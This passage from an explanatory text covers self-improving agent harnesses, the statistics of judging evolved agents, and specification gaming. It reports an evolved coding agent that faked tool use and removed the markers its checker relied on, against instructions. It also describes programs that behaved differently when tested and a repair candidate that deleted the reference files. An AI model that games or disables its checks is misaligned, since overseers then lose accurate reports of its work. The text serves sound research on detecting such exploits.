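Zhang and colleagues tested two reduced versions of the system. In one, the first agent wrote all the edits, so improvements to later agents never improved the editing. This version made progress early on and then slowed. The other had no archive and always modified the latest working agent, so one bad edit held back everything that followed. The full system beat both on both benchmarks. The archive helped by keeping agents that scored lower than their parents, including two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from iterations 4 and 56. A rule that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

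The evolved harnesses also worked in other settings. The best agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, close to the 30.7% scored by the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. The Polyglot agent gained less on SWE-bench, where it scored 24.5% compared with the original agent's 20.0%. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original harness solved 19.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the evolved harness solved 59.5%. Better tools for editing files evidently help with many kinds of programming. However, programming was the only skill tested, and it is also the skill an agent needs to modify itself.

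### Making the improvement procedure editable

Becoming better at reviewing scientific papers does not make an agent better at rewriting its own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine also relied on a fixed procedure, written by people for coding agents, to turn the logs into instructions for the next edit. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed both limitations. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent modifies the program, including its own code. The system kept the archive, and in the main experiments people still wrote the rules for selecting parents and evaluating agents.

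On Polyglot, hyperagents improved from 0.084 to 0.267 on a scale of 0 to 1, a gain similar to the original system's. The researchers then evolved agents for two other tasks in the same run. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a paper. In robot reward design, it writes a reward function, which reinforcement learning uses to train a simulated four-legged robot. During evolution, the reward function had to make the robot walk forward, but in the final test it had to make the robot raise its body as high as possible, which jumping does better than walking or standing.

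An agent that failed the first stage of testing in either job scored zero on all the remaining tasks in both. This has much the same effect as multiplying the scores.

The table gives median test scores over five runs.

| Method | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Same, with instructions rewritten by hand for each job | 0.590 | 0.348 |
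| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

The original system needed manual changes to work outside coding. With those changes it did almost as well as hyperagents, and neither difference was statistically significant. Hyperagents mainly saved people the work of adapting the procedure.

The zeros in paper review exaggerate the improvement. A coin toss would be right about half the time, so the first agent's zero reflects its failure to give answers in the required format rather than its judgement of papers. Some runs of the weaker methods evidently fixed the format, since their confidence intervals reach 0.51 for the original system and 0.56 for the version without an archive. The methods therefore differ partly in how reliably they fixed it, and 0.710 is better compared with a coin toss or with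 the 0.630 of an existing hand-built reviewer.

Zhang and colleagues tested the editable procedure most directly on a job that had played no part in evolution, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze each meta agent and let it produce new task agents for 50 iterations. The original meta agent achieved a median gain of 0.0. Those evolved on paper review and robots achieved 0.630, according to The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving*. In further tests, nearly all of the benefit came from the transferred meta agent rather than the task agent. The evolved meta agents had added records of past performance and a memory of what had worked, which are useful for any job. Here too the first task agent scored zero because of its answer format, so part of the gain probably came from a repair that the meta agents had already learned to make.

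These results show that a procedure for improving agents can itself improve and carry over to a new job, but not that improvement speeds up as it continues. Zhang and colleagues make the same reservation, and the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that existing studies have not yet shown that self-improvement reliably accelerates.

### Limiting what an edit may cost

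The Darwin Gödel Machine selects on an average, so an agent can gain on some tasks by losing others. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *DarwinX*, restrict that exchange. DarwinX runs each harness several times per task and records the share of successes. It then compares the new harness with its parent, using two numbers:

- *g*, the sum of all the changes in success rate;
- *R*, the sum of the losses alone.

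A new harness qualifies if *g* is above zero and *R* is no larger than a fixed tolerance. Suppose the parent succeeds on three tasks with rates of 1.0, 0.6 and 0, and its offspring with rates of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8. Then *g* is 0.5 and *R* is 0.3. Selection on the mean would accept the offspring, but DarwinX rejects it if the tolerance is 0.2. A qualifying harness must then pass repeated tests, including tasks its ancestors could solve, before it becomes a parent. DarwinX can also merge the edits of two lineages that solve different tasks, and it keeps the merged harness only if that harness solves every task that either lineage solved.

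In one experiment, DarwinX evolved a harness on 94 command-line tasks from the TerminalWorld benchmark, using subsets of them to screen candidates. The score on these subsets rose from 0.505 to 1.000. On 41 held-out tasks, the number solved rose from 25 to 28, so the perfect training score was a poor guide to performance on new tasks.

Three extra tasks are also too few to show that the harness improved at all. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, considers only the tasks on which two agents differ and calculates how often fair coin flips would split them at least as unevenly. In the best case, the evolved harness solved three new tasks and every task the original had solved, but three fair coins all land the same way one time in four. If the harness also lost some tasks, the evidence is weaker. Six new tasks and no losses would pass the usual 5% threshold, since six coins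 all land the same way about 3% of the time. At the same rate of improvement, that would take at least 82 held-out tasks.

With GPT-5.5 in place of Claude Opus 4.8, the evolved harness also solved three more tasks than the original, 23 compared with 20. But three of the original harness's runs failed for technical reasons and were counted as unsolved, compared with only one of the evolved harness's. If the original would have solved those three tasks, most or all of the gain disappears. With Opus 4.8, the evolved harness also solved one more task than Claude Code, a commercial harness running the same model. Zhang and colleagues rightly call that margin suggestive rather than decisive.

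Their browser experiment offers much stronger evidence. DarwinX evolved a harness on 300 artificial requests for ten web applications, with a language model judging success. The researchers then tested it on 1,260 other tasks in the same applications, with an exact check of each result. Counting runs that broke the rules as failures, the score rose from 43.5% to 93.0%, too large a difference to be chance on so many tasks. However, the starting agent was built for programming and was weak at using a browser. An existing browser harness with the same model scored 86.1%, so most of the gain brought the agent level with a well-designed alternative, and about seven points went beyond it. The result covers only these ten applications, and others might be harder.

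### Learning from the whole population

A population can solve more tasks than any of its members, as the obstacle experiments with lexicase selection showed, and the same is true of harnesses. In *The View from Nowhere*, Yan, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that in one run on SWE-bench, the agents between them solved nine more of the 60 tasks than the best single agent. Their method, population-centred evolution, tries to combine those abilities by giving the proposer better evidence.

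Before editing a parent, the program picks a task and gathers the records of every agent that has attempted it. A language model compares the successes with the failures, checks which earlier edits made a difference and suggests which files to inspect. On one SWE-bench task, for example, 10 of 17 attempts had submitted no code change, and earlier edits that allowed more retries had not reliably fixed this. The comparison led to a check just before the end of each run that the agent had produced a change. The repair suggested from the parent's log alone was different and less useful.

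Yan and colleagues compared population-centred evolution with group evolution, in which only the selected parents share their records. Both methods used the same models, starting harness and number of generations. On Polyglot, the best agent from population-centred evolution solved an average of 99.4% of the 60 search tasks over three runs, compared with 85.6% for group evolution. Population-centred evolution also used 59% fewer tokens. When they instead gave the proposer a separate summary of each agent, without comparing the agents, the best score stayed close to that of group evolution. This suggests that the comparison helped more than the additional records, but each version in this test was run only once.

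They checked the final scores more carefully than most of these studies did, running the selected agent five more times on the same 60 tasks to see whether its search score was due to luck. An agent with a perfect search score on Polyglot averaged 96.0% over the five repeats and solved only 88.3% of the tasks every time.

The overall Polyglot result of 96.7% combines these repeats with a single run on 165 held-out tasks. Separating the two gives a held-out score of about 97%, compared with about 90% for group evolution and 62% for the starting agent, so the improvement over the starting agent clearly carried over to new exercises. On SWE-bench, the overall lead over group evolution was 3.2 points, or about four of the 140 held-out tasks. Both methods produced agents far better than the starting one, but a difference of four tasks is too small to establish which method is better. Both benchmarks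 test only programming, so they provide little evidence about other kinds of work.

### Evolution or simply more attempts

An evolved harness often lets the model try several times or work for longer. Running the original harness repeatedly could give some of the same benefit without evolution. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, using three models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, with a budget of five attempts per task. One attempt with the original harness solved 68.2% of tasks on average. Five attempts, from which the model itself chose the best, solved 72.3%, and a harness evolved over five rounds solved 67.4%.

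When the methods could also use each task's tests, five ordinary attempts solved 82.0% of tasks at least once, and the five rounds of harness evolution solved 79.0%. Letting the model revise its previous attempt solved the most, 87.1%.

Wang and colleagues then evolved a harness on 45 of the tasks, used 10 others to choose a version and tested it on the remaining 34. The average gain was about zero, with one model improving by 1.2 points, one unchanged and one falling by 1.4. This result has the same weakness as the DarwinX gain. One task is worth 2.9 points, so an improvement of several points could easily go undetected. The search was also short, at five rounds compared with the Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 iterations. The result is good evidence only that harness evolution does not always help.

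The same study found large gains on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could rewrite its harness during play. For example, it wrote tools to compare screens and record routes. The model developed a separate harness for each game and was scored on that same game, so the gain is closer to learning within a lifetime than to evolving a harness for later use.

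Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, divided the gains from evolution into three parts. To measure the effect of computation, they gave the original harness as much computation as the evolved one and recorded any improvement. They then removed rules that fitted only the benchmark and counted the resulting loss as overfitting. In 21 experiments with a significant gain, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain on average and computation for 14%, so at most about a third could be general improvement.

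Their clearest case is a harness for a very small model in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Its success rate on the search tasks rose from 0% to 100%. By then, the harness had grown to 503 lines, including a table of the usual locations of 47 kinds of object, and it never called the language model. On SWE-bench, by contrast, most of the gain remained after both corrections. Even so, two of the four SWE-bench harnesses evolved with one of the methods did worse than the original on held-out tasks.

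Held-out tasks from the same benchmark may not reveal this kind of overfitting. If new ALFWorld tasks use the same objects and wording, a table of likely places will help there too, but it would be useless in a different simulation. Testing on another benchmark is therefore more informative than adding tasks from the same one.

### One harness for five benchmarks

Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, used several benchmarks for both evolution and testing. In each of five rounds, the agent attempted 12 new tasks from each of five benchmarks, which included command-line work, banking customers' requests and software repair. The agent's own model then read the records of all 60 attempts and rewrote the harness, which began as a 49-line program. The number of lines it could add fell from 500 in the first round to 100 in the last. This limit discouraged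 rules for individual tasks, which had accumulated in earlier trials without a limit.

A new harness replaced the old one if it passed a few technical checks, whatever its score, so there was no selection between versions. The scores affected evolution only because the model read them.

On held-out tasks from the same five benchmarks, average scores rose by 5.3 points with GLM-5.3 and 5.0 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Both intervals exclude zero, and three runs with GPT-5.6 Sol ended within a point of each other. The evolved harnesses did about as well as Claude Code and Codex, which engineers had built. GLM-5.3-Flash gained 1.9 points, but this gain is uncertain. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 9.2 points because it had added code that shortened long conversations by deleting earlier messages, including the user's requests. When runs then became longer, the model misidentified the cause and shortened the conversations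 further. Comparing the new version's score with the old one's might have stopped this.

Xu tested the GPT-5.6 Sol harness on five more benchmarks that had played no part in its evolution.

| Benchmark | Starting harness | Evolved harness | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 78.0 | 78.0 | 80.0 |
| DeepSWE | 62.3 | 67.9 | 62.3 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 34.0 | 90.0 | 93.0 |
| APEX-Agents | 49.6 | 50.2 | 51.4 |
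| Claw-Eval | 68.5 | 68.6 | 69.5 |
| Average | 58.5 | 70.9 | 71.2 |

Nearly all of the 12.5-point average gain comes from BrowseComp-Plus, where agents search a large collection of documents. The starting harness passed the full result of every search to the model, which exceeded the model's input limit and ended the run on 65 tasks. The evolved harness shortened long results, and with it the model answered 57 of those tasks correctly. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was 1.6 points, with an interval that includes zero.

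This harness is general in a limited but useful way. It removed faults that can stop a run on any kind of task, and it did not measurably reduce performance on the four benchmarks where those faults were rare. There is little evidence that it made the model better at unfamiliar problems.

The experiment also does not show that mixing benchmarks caused the transfer, because Xu did not evolve harnesses on one benchmark at a time for comparison. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent evolved on SWE-bench alone did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent evolved on Polyglot. When an agent fails different tasks for the same reason, one benchmark may be enough to find the repair. Mixing should matter more when a repair for one kind of task harms another, but then the batch has to include tasks of the kind that is harmed. Xu later continued evolution on Claw-Eval, adding 20 old tasks to each batch as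 a safeguard. The score on Claw-Eval's image and video tasks rose by 10.4 points, while the score on GAIA2, one of the original benchmarks, fell from 47 to 38. A new rule had made one category of GAIA2 tasks impossible, and none of the old tasks in that batch belonged to that category.

Keeping a separate harness for each family of tasks avoids such conflicts. Zhou (2026), in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, did this for text-based games, using a single model to play, rewrite the harness and revise the rewriting procedure. Scores rose by 15 to 39 percentage points in four games of moderate difficulty. Evolution brought no improvement in NetHack, which was too hard for the model. Evolving a specialised harness still requires the model to succeed often enough that better edits score higher than worse ones.

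## Checking what a high-scoring agent has learned

DarwinX evolved a command-line harness that scored 1.000 on the screening tasks but solved only three more held-out tasks than the original harness. An agent can earn a high score without having the ability the score was meant to measure. The agent may have been lucky, repeated a memorised sequence of moves, or exploited a flaw in the scoring. Luck is the first thing to rule out, because the check is simple and the other checks need a reliable score.

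### Testing the winner again

Most agents score differently from one trial to the next. A game may start after a random delay, and a language model may answer the same question in different ways. The highest of many scores usually belongs to an agent that scored above its own average in that trial.

Suppose 100 equally able agents would each average 50 points over many games, with a standard deviation of 10 points from game to game. A program runs each agent for one game and picks the highest scorer. If the scores follow a bell curve, the winner is expected to score about 75, or 2.5 standard deviations above the average. Because it is no more able than the others, its expected score in the next game is still 50.

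Statisticians call this the winner's curse. In the example, the best of four agents would score about 10 points too high and the best of 100 about 25. Running each of the 100 agents 25 times would cut the standard deviation of its average to 2 and the winner's excess to 5 points, but it would take 2,500 games. Picking a winner after one game each and then running only that agent for another 100 games takes 200 games in total. The average of those 100 new games has a standard deviation of 1 and no upward bias.

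The new games remove the bias only if they play no part in choosing the winner. Such and colleagues chose their elite by its average over 30 extra games, so those games were part of the selection. If the ten networks they compared were equally able, with a standard deviation of 10 points per game, the highest average would still be about 3 points too high. An unbiased estimate of the chosen network's score requires running it again on new games.

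In a real population some agents are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for that part. If the agents' true abilities have a standard deviation of *s*, and independent errors of measurement have a standard deviation of *e*, the genuine share of the lead is

*s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

When *s* and *e* are both 10, the best of 100 agents scores about 35 points above the average, but it is really only half that far ahead.

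Hu and Tang measured the effect in language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions. The program scored them on a small set of test items, the same set every round, and kept the best one if it beat the current version. With 16 items, the final score on those items was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on 600 held-out items. With 256 items, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

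They found the same problem in GEPA, an existing program that evolves prompts and picks the one with the best score on a validation set. The table shows its reported and actual improvement, in percentage points, when the validation set had 16 items.

| Task | Gain on the validation items | Gain on held-out items |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying questions | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Sorting bank customers' requests | 18.8 | 1.2 |
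| School mathematics | 6.2 | −0.9 |

With 256 validation items, the two gains differed by at most 3 points. Yet the prompts GEPA found with 256 items were no better on the held-out items than those it found with 16, perhaps because the small set let it try many more prompts for the same amount of testing. A score can therefore be good enough to guide a search even when it is too noisy to measure what the search achieved. In Hu and Tang's own loops, however, the larger set led to better instructions for classifying questions, though not for mathematics.

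Stricter rules for accepting a change did not help. When Hu and Tang required a statistically significant improvement on the 16 items, the real improvement shrank by 7 and 12 points in the two question-classification experiments. Correcting the reported gain with the loop's records worked on average but left errors of up to 8.5 points in individual settings, because candidates tested on the same items share part of their error.

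Scoring only the first and latest instructions on 64 items not used in selection worked better. It removed the average bias and took about a tenth of the resources used by the search. A single estimate was still off by about 6 points, as large as many of the improvements that papers on harness evolution report. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting a gain of a few points takes a few hundred items. Their experiments covered only instructions for short tasks, and they expect the winner's curse to be larger for agents whose behaviour varies more from run to run.

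### Changing the conditions

The 61 Atari games in the study were deterministic, so the same moves always led to the same result. An agent could therefore do well by memorising a sequence of moves, without responding to the game at all. Retesting a champion would not have revealed this, because it would have got exactly the same score every time.

Hausknecht and colleagues evolved agents on random noise instead of the screen, and those agents show how far memorising could go. The noise came from a fixed seed, so the same series of images appeared in every game. The images contained no information about enemies or obstacles, but each one marked a moment in time, so a network could evolve to move left at the first image, fire at the second and so on. Since the game never varied, moves that had worked once would work every time.

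These agents played far better than random and about as well as the older reinforcement-learning method SARSA(λ). Averaged over the 61 games, NEAT given noise as input did as well as conventional neuroevolution given the positions of objects on the screen.

The test also shows that NEAT and HyperNEAT learned more than a fixed sequence when given object positions, because both did significantly better with them than with noise. For HyperNEAT, object positions raised the average z-score by 1.12 over noise, while pixels raised it by only 0.32, which was not a significant difference. The pixel agents had not necessarily memorised their games, and some probably did respond to the screen, but their average score is not evidence that they did. Without the noise agents for comparison, that score could have been mistaken for proof that HyperNEAT had learned to play from pixels.

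Any agent can be checked in the same way, by removing the information that the task is supposed to require and seeing whether the score falls. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a case from Ellefsen and colleagues' work on networks that learn which foods are poisonous. Some high-scoring networks had almost no connections and ignored most of the information about the food. The researchers found that their program had always alternated edible and poisonous items, so a network only had to alternate between eating and refusing, using its last reward to determine which to do next. This stopped working once the items came in random order.

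Another way to expose memorising is to disturb the agent while it acts. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, took NEAT agents that had evolved on the deterministic games and compared them with NEAT agents that had evolved with occasional random moves. They looked for a disturbance that would ruin the first group and leave the second almost unharmed, and tried three:

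- The game began after a random wait of up to 499 frames. This changed the memorising agents' scores in every game except Pitfall, where they scored zero anyway. But it also badly hurt the agents that had evolved with random moves, so it did not separate the two groups well.
- In each frame there was a small chance of a random move. A chance of 0.005, or one frame in 200, was enough to make the memorising agents' scores collapse. At that rate, the chance of getting through 1,000 frames (about 16 seconds of play) without a random move is only 0.7%, and after one wrong move the rest of a memorised sequence may no longer fit the game.
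- In some frames, the game repeated the agent's last move for an extra frame. This did as much damage to the memorising agents as random moves did, and had very little effect on the others.

Repeating moves is therefore the best of the three tests. The agents that tolerated it scored lower in undisturbed games than the memorising agents, so choosing agents by undisturbed score would have favoured the wrong group.

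A similar test has become standard. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) argues that the deterministic games could not distinguish robust agents from ones that relied on memorised moves. It proposes "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous move instead of carrying out its new one. The paper tests this with the Brute, an algorithm that deliberately exploits the lack of randomness, and finds that sticky actions separate it from methods that learn more robust behaviour. The Atari software now includes sticky actions as an option. *Dopamine* (2018), which describes a software framework for reinforcement-learning research, reports that they usually lowered the scores of two well-known learning methods, but that both still learned and the better one stayed ahead.

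Hausknecht and Stone ask whether an agent that has memorised many deterministic games counts as general. An algorithm that can memorise any game is general in a narrow sense, since it achieves a high score on each one. But the agents it produces depend on exact copies of the games they evolved on, which is close to the opposite of what most people want from a general agent.

Physical systems can depend on fixed conditions too. Lehman and colleagues describe an electronic circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations it did so perfectly, but only at the temperature of the laboratory and on the chip used for evolution, because it relied on small manufacturing peculiarities of that chip. More tests on the same chip at the same temperature would not have revealed this. An agent may come to depend on any condition that stays constant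 during evolution, so a test should vary as many of those conditions as will vary in use.

### Watching how the agent earns its score

An agent can respond to its inputs, survive random disturbances and still earn its points in a way nobody intended. Researchers can find this out by watching the agent.

In the Atari study, conventional neuroevolution produced an agent that scored 99,800 in Kung Fu Master, where the best recorded human score was 65,130. The player is supposed to advance through the map and defeat enemies, but this agent stood still and hit the enemies that came to it. In Beam Rider, a HyperNEAT agent moved the joystick rapidly left and right to stay between the lanes, where nothing could hit it. It had to leave this position to fire, so it did not match the best human score.

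Hausknecht and colleagues report that other agents found loops that earned points indefinitely in Gopher, Elevator Action and Krull. In Krull, completing a repeatable sequence earns an extra life, so the agent never has to run out of lives. These scores were finite only because the program stopped every game after 50,000 frames. A researcher can look for loops by raising this limit. If the score rises in proportion, the agent may have found a loop, and a recording of its play will show whether it has.

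Whether this counts as failure depends on why someone evolved the agent. The Kung Fu Master agent succeeded if the aim was the highest possible score, but if the score was supposed to measure skill at exploring and fighting, both the score and the comparison with the human record are misleading. Conventional neuroevolution also beat the human records in Bowling and Video Pinball, although it had the lowest average of the four algorithms with object inputs. Hausknecht and colleagues suggest that simple strategies work unusually well in these three games.

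Evolution strategies also find exploits. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used a simple evolution strategy to train networks for eight Atari games, then tested each final network in 30 new runs of its game. One of the Q*bert networks averaged 263,242 points, with a standard deviation of 433,050. No network from the other evolution strategy in the study averaged more than 12,775. Lehman and colleagues report that after the agent completed the first level in a particular way, the game did not move on to the second. Instead, the platforms blinked and the agent collected points until time ran out, reaching nearly a million. The game's original developers had not known about this bug.

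An average of 263,242 with such a large spread is consistent with a network that triggers the bug in about a quarter of its games and scores very little in the rest. A single test game would have made the network look either extremely good or poor. Even the average of 30 games doesn't represent a typical game, so it helps to look at the individual scores before watching any recordings.

A more precise measure doesn't always close a loophole. According to Lehman and colleagues, Peter Krcah wanted to evolve simulated creatures that could jump, and first scored each one by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Some creatures did well simply by being tall, without moving. He then measured how far the block that had started lowest rose above the ground, so a tall creature that stood still would score nothing. Some of the new creatures scored almost ten times as high as before. When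 he looked at them, he found long thin poles with heavy blocks on top, which kicked off and fell on their heads, swinging the foot of the pole high into the air.

From the numbers alone, this would have looked like a great success. Lehman and colleagues describe several similar cases in which a sudden or suspiciously easy success was the first sign of a problem. In one, controllers for stopping aircraft on a carrier became nearly perfect almost at once. They applied forces so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory, and the simulator sometimes recorded the force as zero.

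A surprising result may also be genuine. Babak Hodjat's team evolved a set of rules for a signal-routing problem that seemed too small to be correct. They suspected an exploit, so they tested the rules on every possible input, and every answer was right. The solution relied on the order in which the program evaluated its rules. When exhaustive testing is possible, it is better evidence than intuition about what a solution should look like.

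Lehman and colleagues chose the 32 stories in the collection from about 90 that researchers submitted, partly because they were surprising. The stories therefore show how varied exploits can be but not how often they occur. The collection also describes many repairs that worked. Once researchers closed the loopholes, the same methods often evolved creatures that walked and swam properly.

### When the agent can change what the scorer reads

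The agents in these games and simulations could exploit the scoring only through their behaviour. A harness that rewrites its own code may also be able to alter the records its score depends on.

The language model in the Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes faked tool use. Instead of running a test, it wrote text that looked like a successful test run. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues set the system to work on this fault. Whenever an agent actually used a tool, its code put a marker in the log, and a separate program checked for those markers in text the model had written itself. On each of three programming tasks, an agent could score one point for showing no sign of faked tool use and a second for using real tools throughout.

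One agent reached an average of 1.67 by making real progress. Its lineage had improved the logs to show fake tool use more clearly, and had tried ways of removing the fakes from the output. Another agent reached the perfect score of 2 after two edits. It had removed the markers that the checking program looked for, although its instructions told it not to change them. The program therefore found nothing, and the model could fake tool use as before.

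Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking. If they had picked the agent with the highest score, they would have chosen the one that disabled the check over the one that partly solved the problem. They discovered the trick by reading the edit, which is possible because a harness's genome is code that people can read, unlike the weights of a neural network.

The researchers hid the checking functions from the agents while the agents edited themselves, and they report that objective hacking was more frequent when the functions were visible. They give no counts, so the size of the effect is unknown. The effect is plausible because an agent that can read the scoring code can work out which changes would satisfy it. But hiding the code did not prevent the perfect score in this run, apparently because the instructions mentioned the markers.

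Evolution can get around a hidden test even when the evolving programs cannot read or reason. Lehman and colleagues describe how Charles Ofria tried to stop small self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He paused the system after every mutation, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed constant for a while and then started to rise again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and programs had evolved that stopped copying themselves whenever they received those inputs, so they appeared not to copy at all and passed the test.

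Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. Programs evolved that performed the speed-raising tasks only some of the time. A program that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and it could then copy itself faster than its competitors. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying speed along each lineage in the normal environment and deleting any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors had.

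Ofria's test failed because it decided which programs survived. This made it part of the fitness measure, so any program that behaved differently during the test had an advantage. The same applies to every check described so far. A noise test or a disturbance is informative when someone uses it once on a finished agent. If the evolutionary algorithm uses it to discard candidates in every generation, evolution will favour whatever passes, and researchers will need a different test to find out what the surviving agents have learned.

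### Whether more tasks prevent exploits

Requiring an agent to do well on many tasks removes some exploits but not all. People often hope it will remove all of them, because they assume no trick works on every task.

Suppose an agent scores 0.5 on every task, the highest possible score is 1, and the agent's fitness is its mean score across tasks. The table compares how much four changes to the agent would raise its fitness.

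| Change to the agent | 1 task | 10 tasks | 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trick that gives a perfect score on one task | +0.5 | +0.05 | +0.005 |
| A real skill that gives a perfect score on one task | +0.5 | +0.05 | +0.005 |
| A real ability that adds 0.1 on every task | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| A flaw in the scoring that gives a perfect score on every task | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

With one task, the trick raises fitness five times as much as the general ability does. With ten tasks, the general ability raises it twice as much as the trick, and with 100 tasks, 20 times as much. To that extent, the hope that more tasks will favor general ability is justified. Standing still wins points in Kung Fu Master but would be useless in Pong, so selecting on both games reduces the habit's advantage.

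Exploiting a flaw that all the tasks share remains just as valuable when more tasks are added. It is worth five times as much as the general ability, however many tasks there are. As tasks are added, it goes from being worth the same as a skill that helps on only one task to being worth 100 times as much. Adding tasks slows legitimate progress because each single-task skill counts for less, while one exploit still raises every score at once.

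Other ways of combining scores make little difference. If fitness is the minimum score, a trick on one task helps only if that task was the agent's weakest, but exploiting a flaw shared by all the tasks raises the weakest score too. Lexicase selection rewards tricks more, since having the sole highest score on one of ten tasks is enough for an agent to be chosen as a parent about one time in ten. A limit on score losses, such as the one in DarwinX, does not prevent agents from exploiting a shared flaw, because no task score goes down.

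The Darwin Gödel Machine got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking program used to detect faked tool use. All three tasks used the same program, so this raised all three scores. Zhang and colleagues had used only three tasks because a model that fakes tool use on one task is likely to do so on others. Three hundred tasks with the same checking program would have given the same perfect score and made it look more convincing.

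A shared flaw can even reward candidates that did nothing to exploit it. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment with GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty computer programs. GenProg scored each candidate by how closely its output matched the correct output, which was stored in files. One candidate deleted the files. The scoring program then had nothing to compare, so it gave every candidate in the population a perfect score, though most were still broken. Selection could no longer favor good repairs over bad ones, and adding more test files in the same place would not have helped.

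All 61 Atari games shared the same flaw, a lack of randomness, and the noise agents did well across the whole set. Adding games did not make memorising harder, because evolution started afresh for each game and each agent had to store only one sequence. It would have made memorising harder for a single agent that played all 61, because that agent would have had to store a sequence for each. How much extra tasks help therefore depends on whether an exploit has to be found again for each one.

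When a simulated robot's tasks all run in one physics simulator, exploiting an error in that simulator can raise its score on many of them. In Karl Sims's work on virtual creatures, some swimmers reached impossible speeds by twitching small body parts, because the simulator's errors accumulated during fast movements and gave them extra energy. A similar trick could help in any task in the same simulator that rewards speed.

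These arguments rest on arithmetic and individual cases. None of the studies increased the number of tasks step by step and counted the exploits at each step. Chalmers ran a similar test on learning rules, but measured their scores on new tasks. The experiment with exploits would be worth doing, with some flaws planted in single tasks and others in the scoring shared by all tasks.

Held-out tasks also fail to expose a flaw in the scoring program if that program scores them too. The agent that removed the markers would have scored perfectly on any number of new programming tasks. A second measure of success with as little as possible in common with the first, such as a record of tool use kept outside the agent's code, would have exposed it. DarwinX's browser experiment similarly judged success one way during evolution and another way in the final test. For a simulated robot, the second measure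 could be another simulator or a trial on real hardware. If the agent does well by one measure and badly by the other, someone should watch its runs before trusting either score.

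## Predicting what an evolved agent will pursue

Recordings and repeated tests show how an agent earns its score in situations it has already faced. Using a generalist more widely also requires predicting what it will do in new situations. An agent with fixed responses will probably fail there, as the Atari agents with memorised moves did when the game repeated a move. An agent that plans towards a goal could stay competent but pursue something the fitness score never measured.

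### Purpose and goal

Candidate A in the charger example drives half the remaining distance on each move. Selection favoured A because it ended up close to the charger, but A doesn't aim at the charger. Its single neuron multiplies the distance by 0.5, and nothing in the network represents where the robot should end up. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses "purpose" for what a system was selected to do and "goal" for what the system itself aims at. A bottle cap has a purpose, since someone chose its shape to keep water in a bottle, but it has no goal.

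A system has a goal in this sense only if it is an optimizer, meaning that it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Another robot would be an optimizer if it considered many possible moves, predicted how far each would leave it from the charger, and made the one with the smallest predicted distance. A robot controlled by a single neuron with *w* = 1 and *b* = 0 would also drive straight to the charger, but without comparing moves, so you couldn't tell the two apart by watching them drive.

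If an evolutionary algorithm produces an agent that searches in this way, the agent is a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for "below", chosen as the opposite of "meta"). The evolutionary algorithm is the base optimizer, and fitness is the base objective. The objective the agent uses in its own search is the mesa-objective. The experimenter writes only the fitness function, and the mesa-objective is whatever internal objective happened to produce good scores during selection.

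Evolved harnesses include an example that people can read. The best SWE-bench agent found by the Darwin Gödel Machine makes several attempts at a task and uses a language model to choose among them, which fits the definition at least loosely. The benchmark's tests determined the agent's fitness, but the agent chooses an attempt based on the language model's evaluation. The tests and the evaluation will often agree, but the agent could choose an attempt that only looks correct and fails the tests.

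A search of this kind would be much harder to recognise in a neural network. Hubinger and colleagues argued mostly from theory, partly because "optimizer" has no precise general definition and partly because researchers could learn little from looking inside a network. They could point to networks whose designers had built in planning, and to recurrent networks that had learned optimisation procedures when trained to do so. They expected search that no one had intended mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

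The delta rule that evolved in Chalmers's experiment is a borderline case of mesa-optimization. It adjusts weights to reduce an error, so it optimises something, but Chalmers had designed a genome that could encode only learning rules. Hubinger and colleagues call this meta-optimization, and reserve "mesa-optimization" for search that appears because it helps with some other task.

### A model of task variety

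Hubinger and colleagues expect search to become more useful as an agent's tasks become more varied. They measure the effort of a search in bits. Each bit halves the number of remaining candidate behaviours, so ten bits are enough to pick one out of 1,024.

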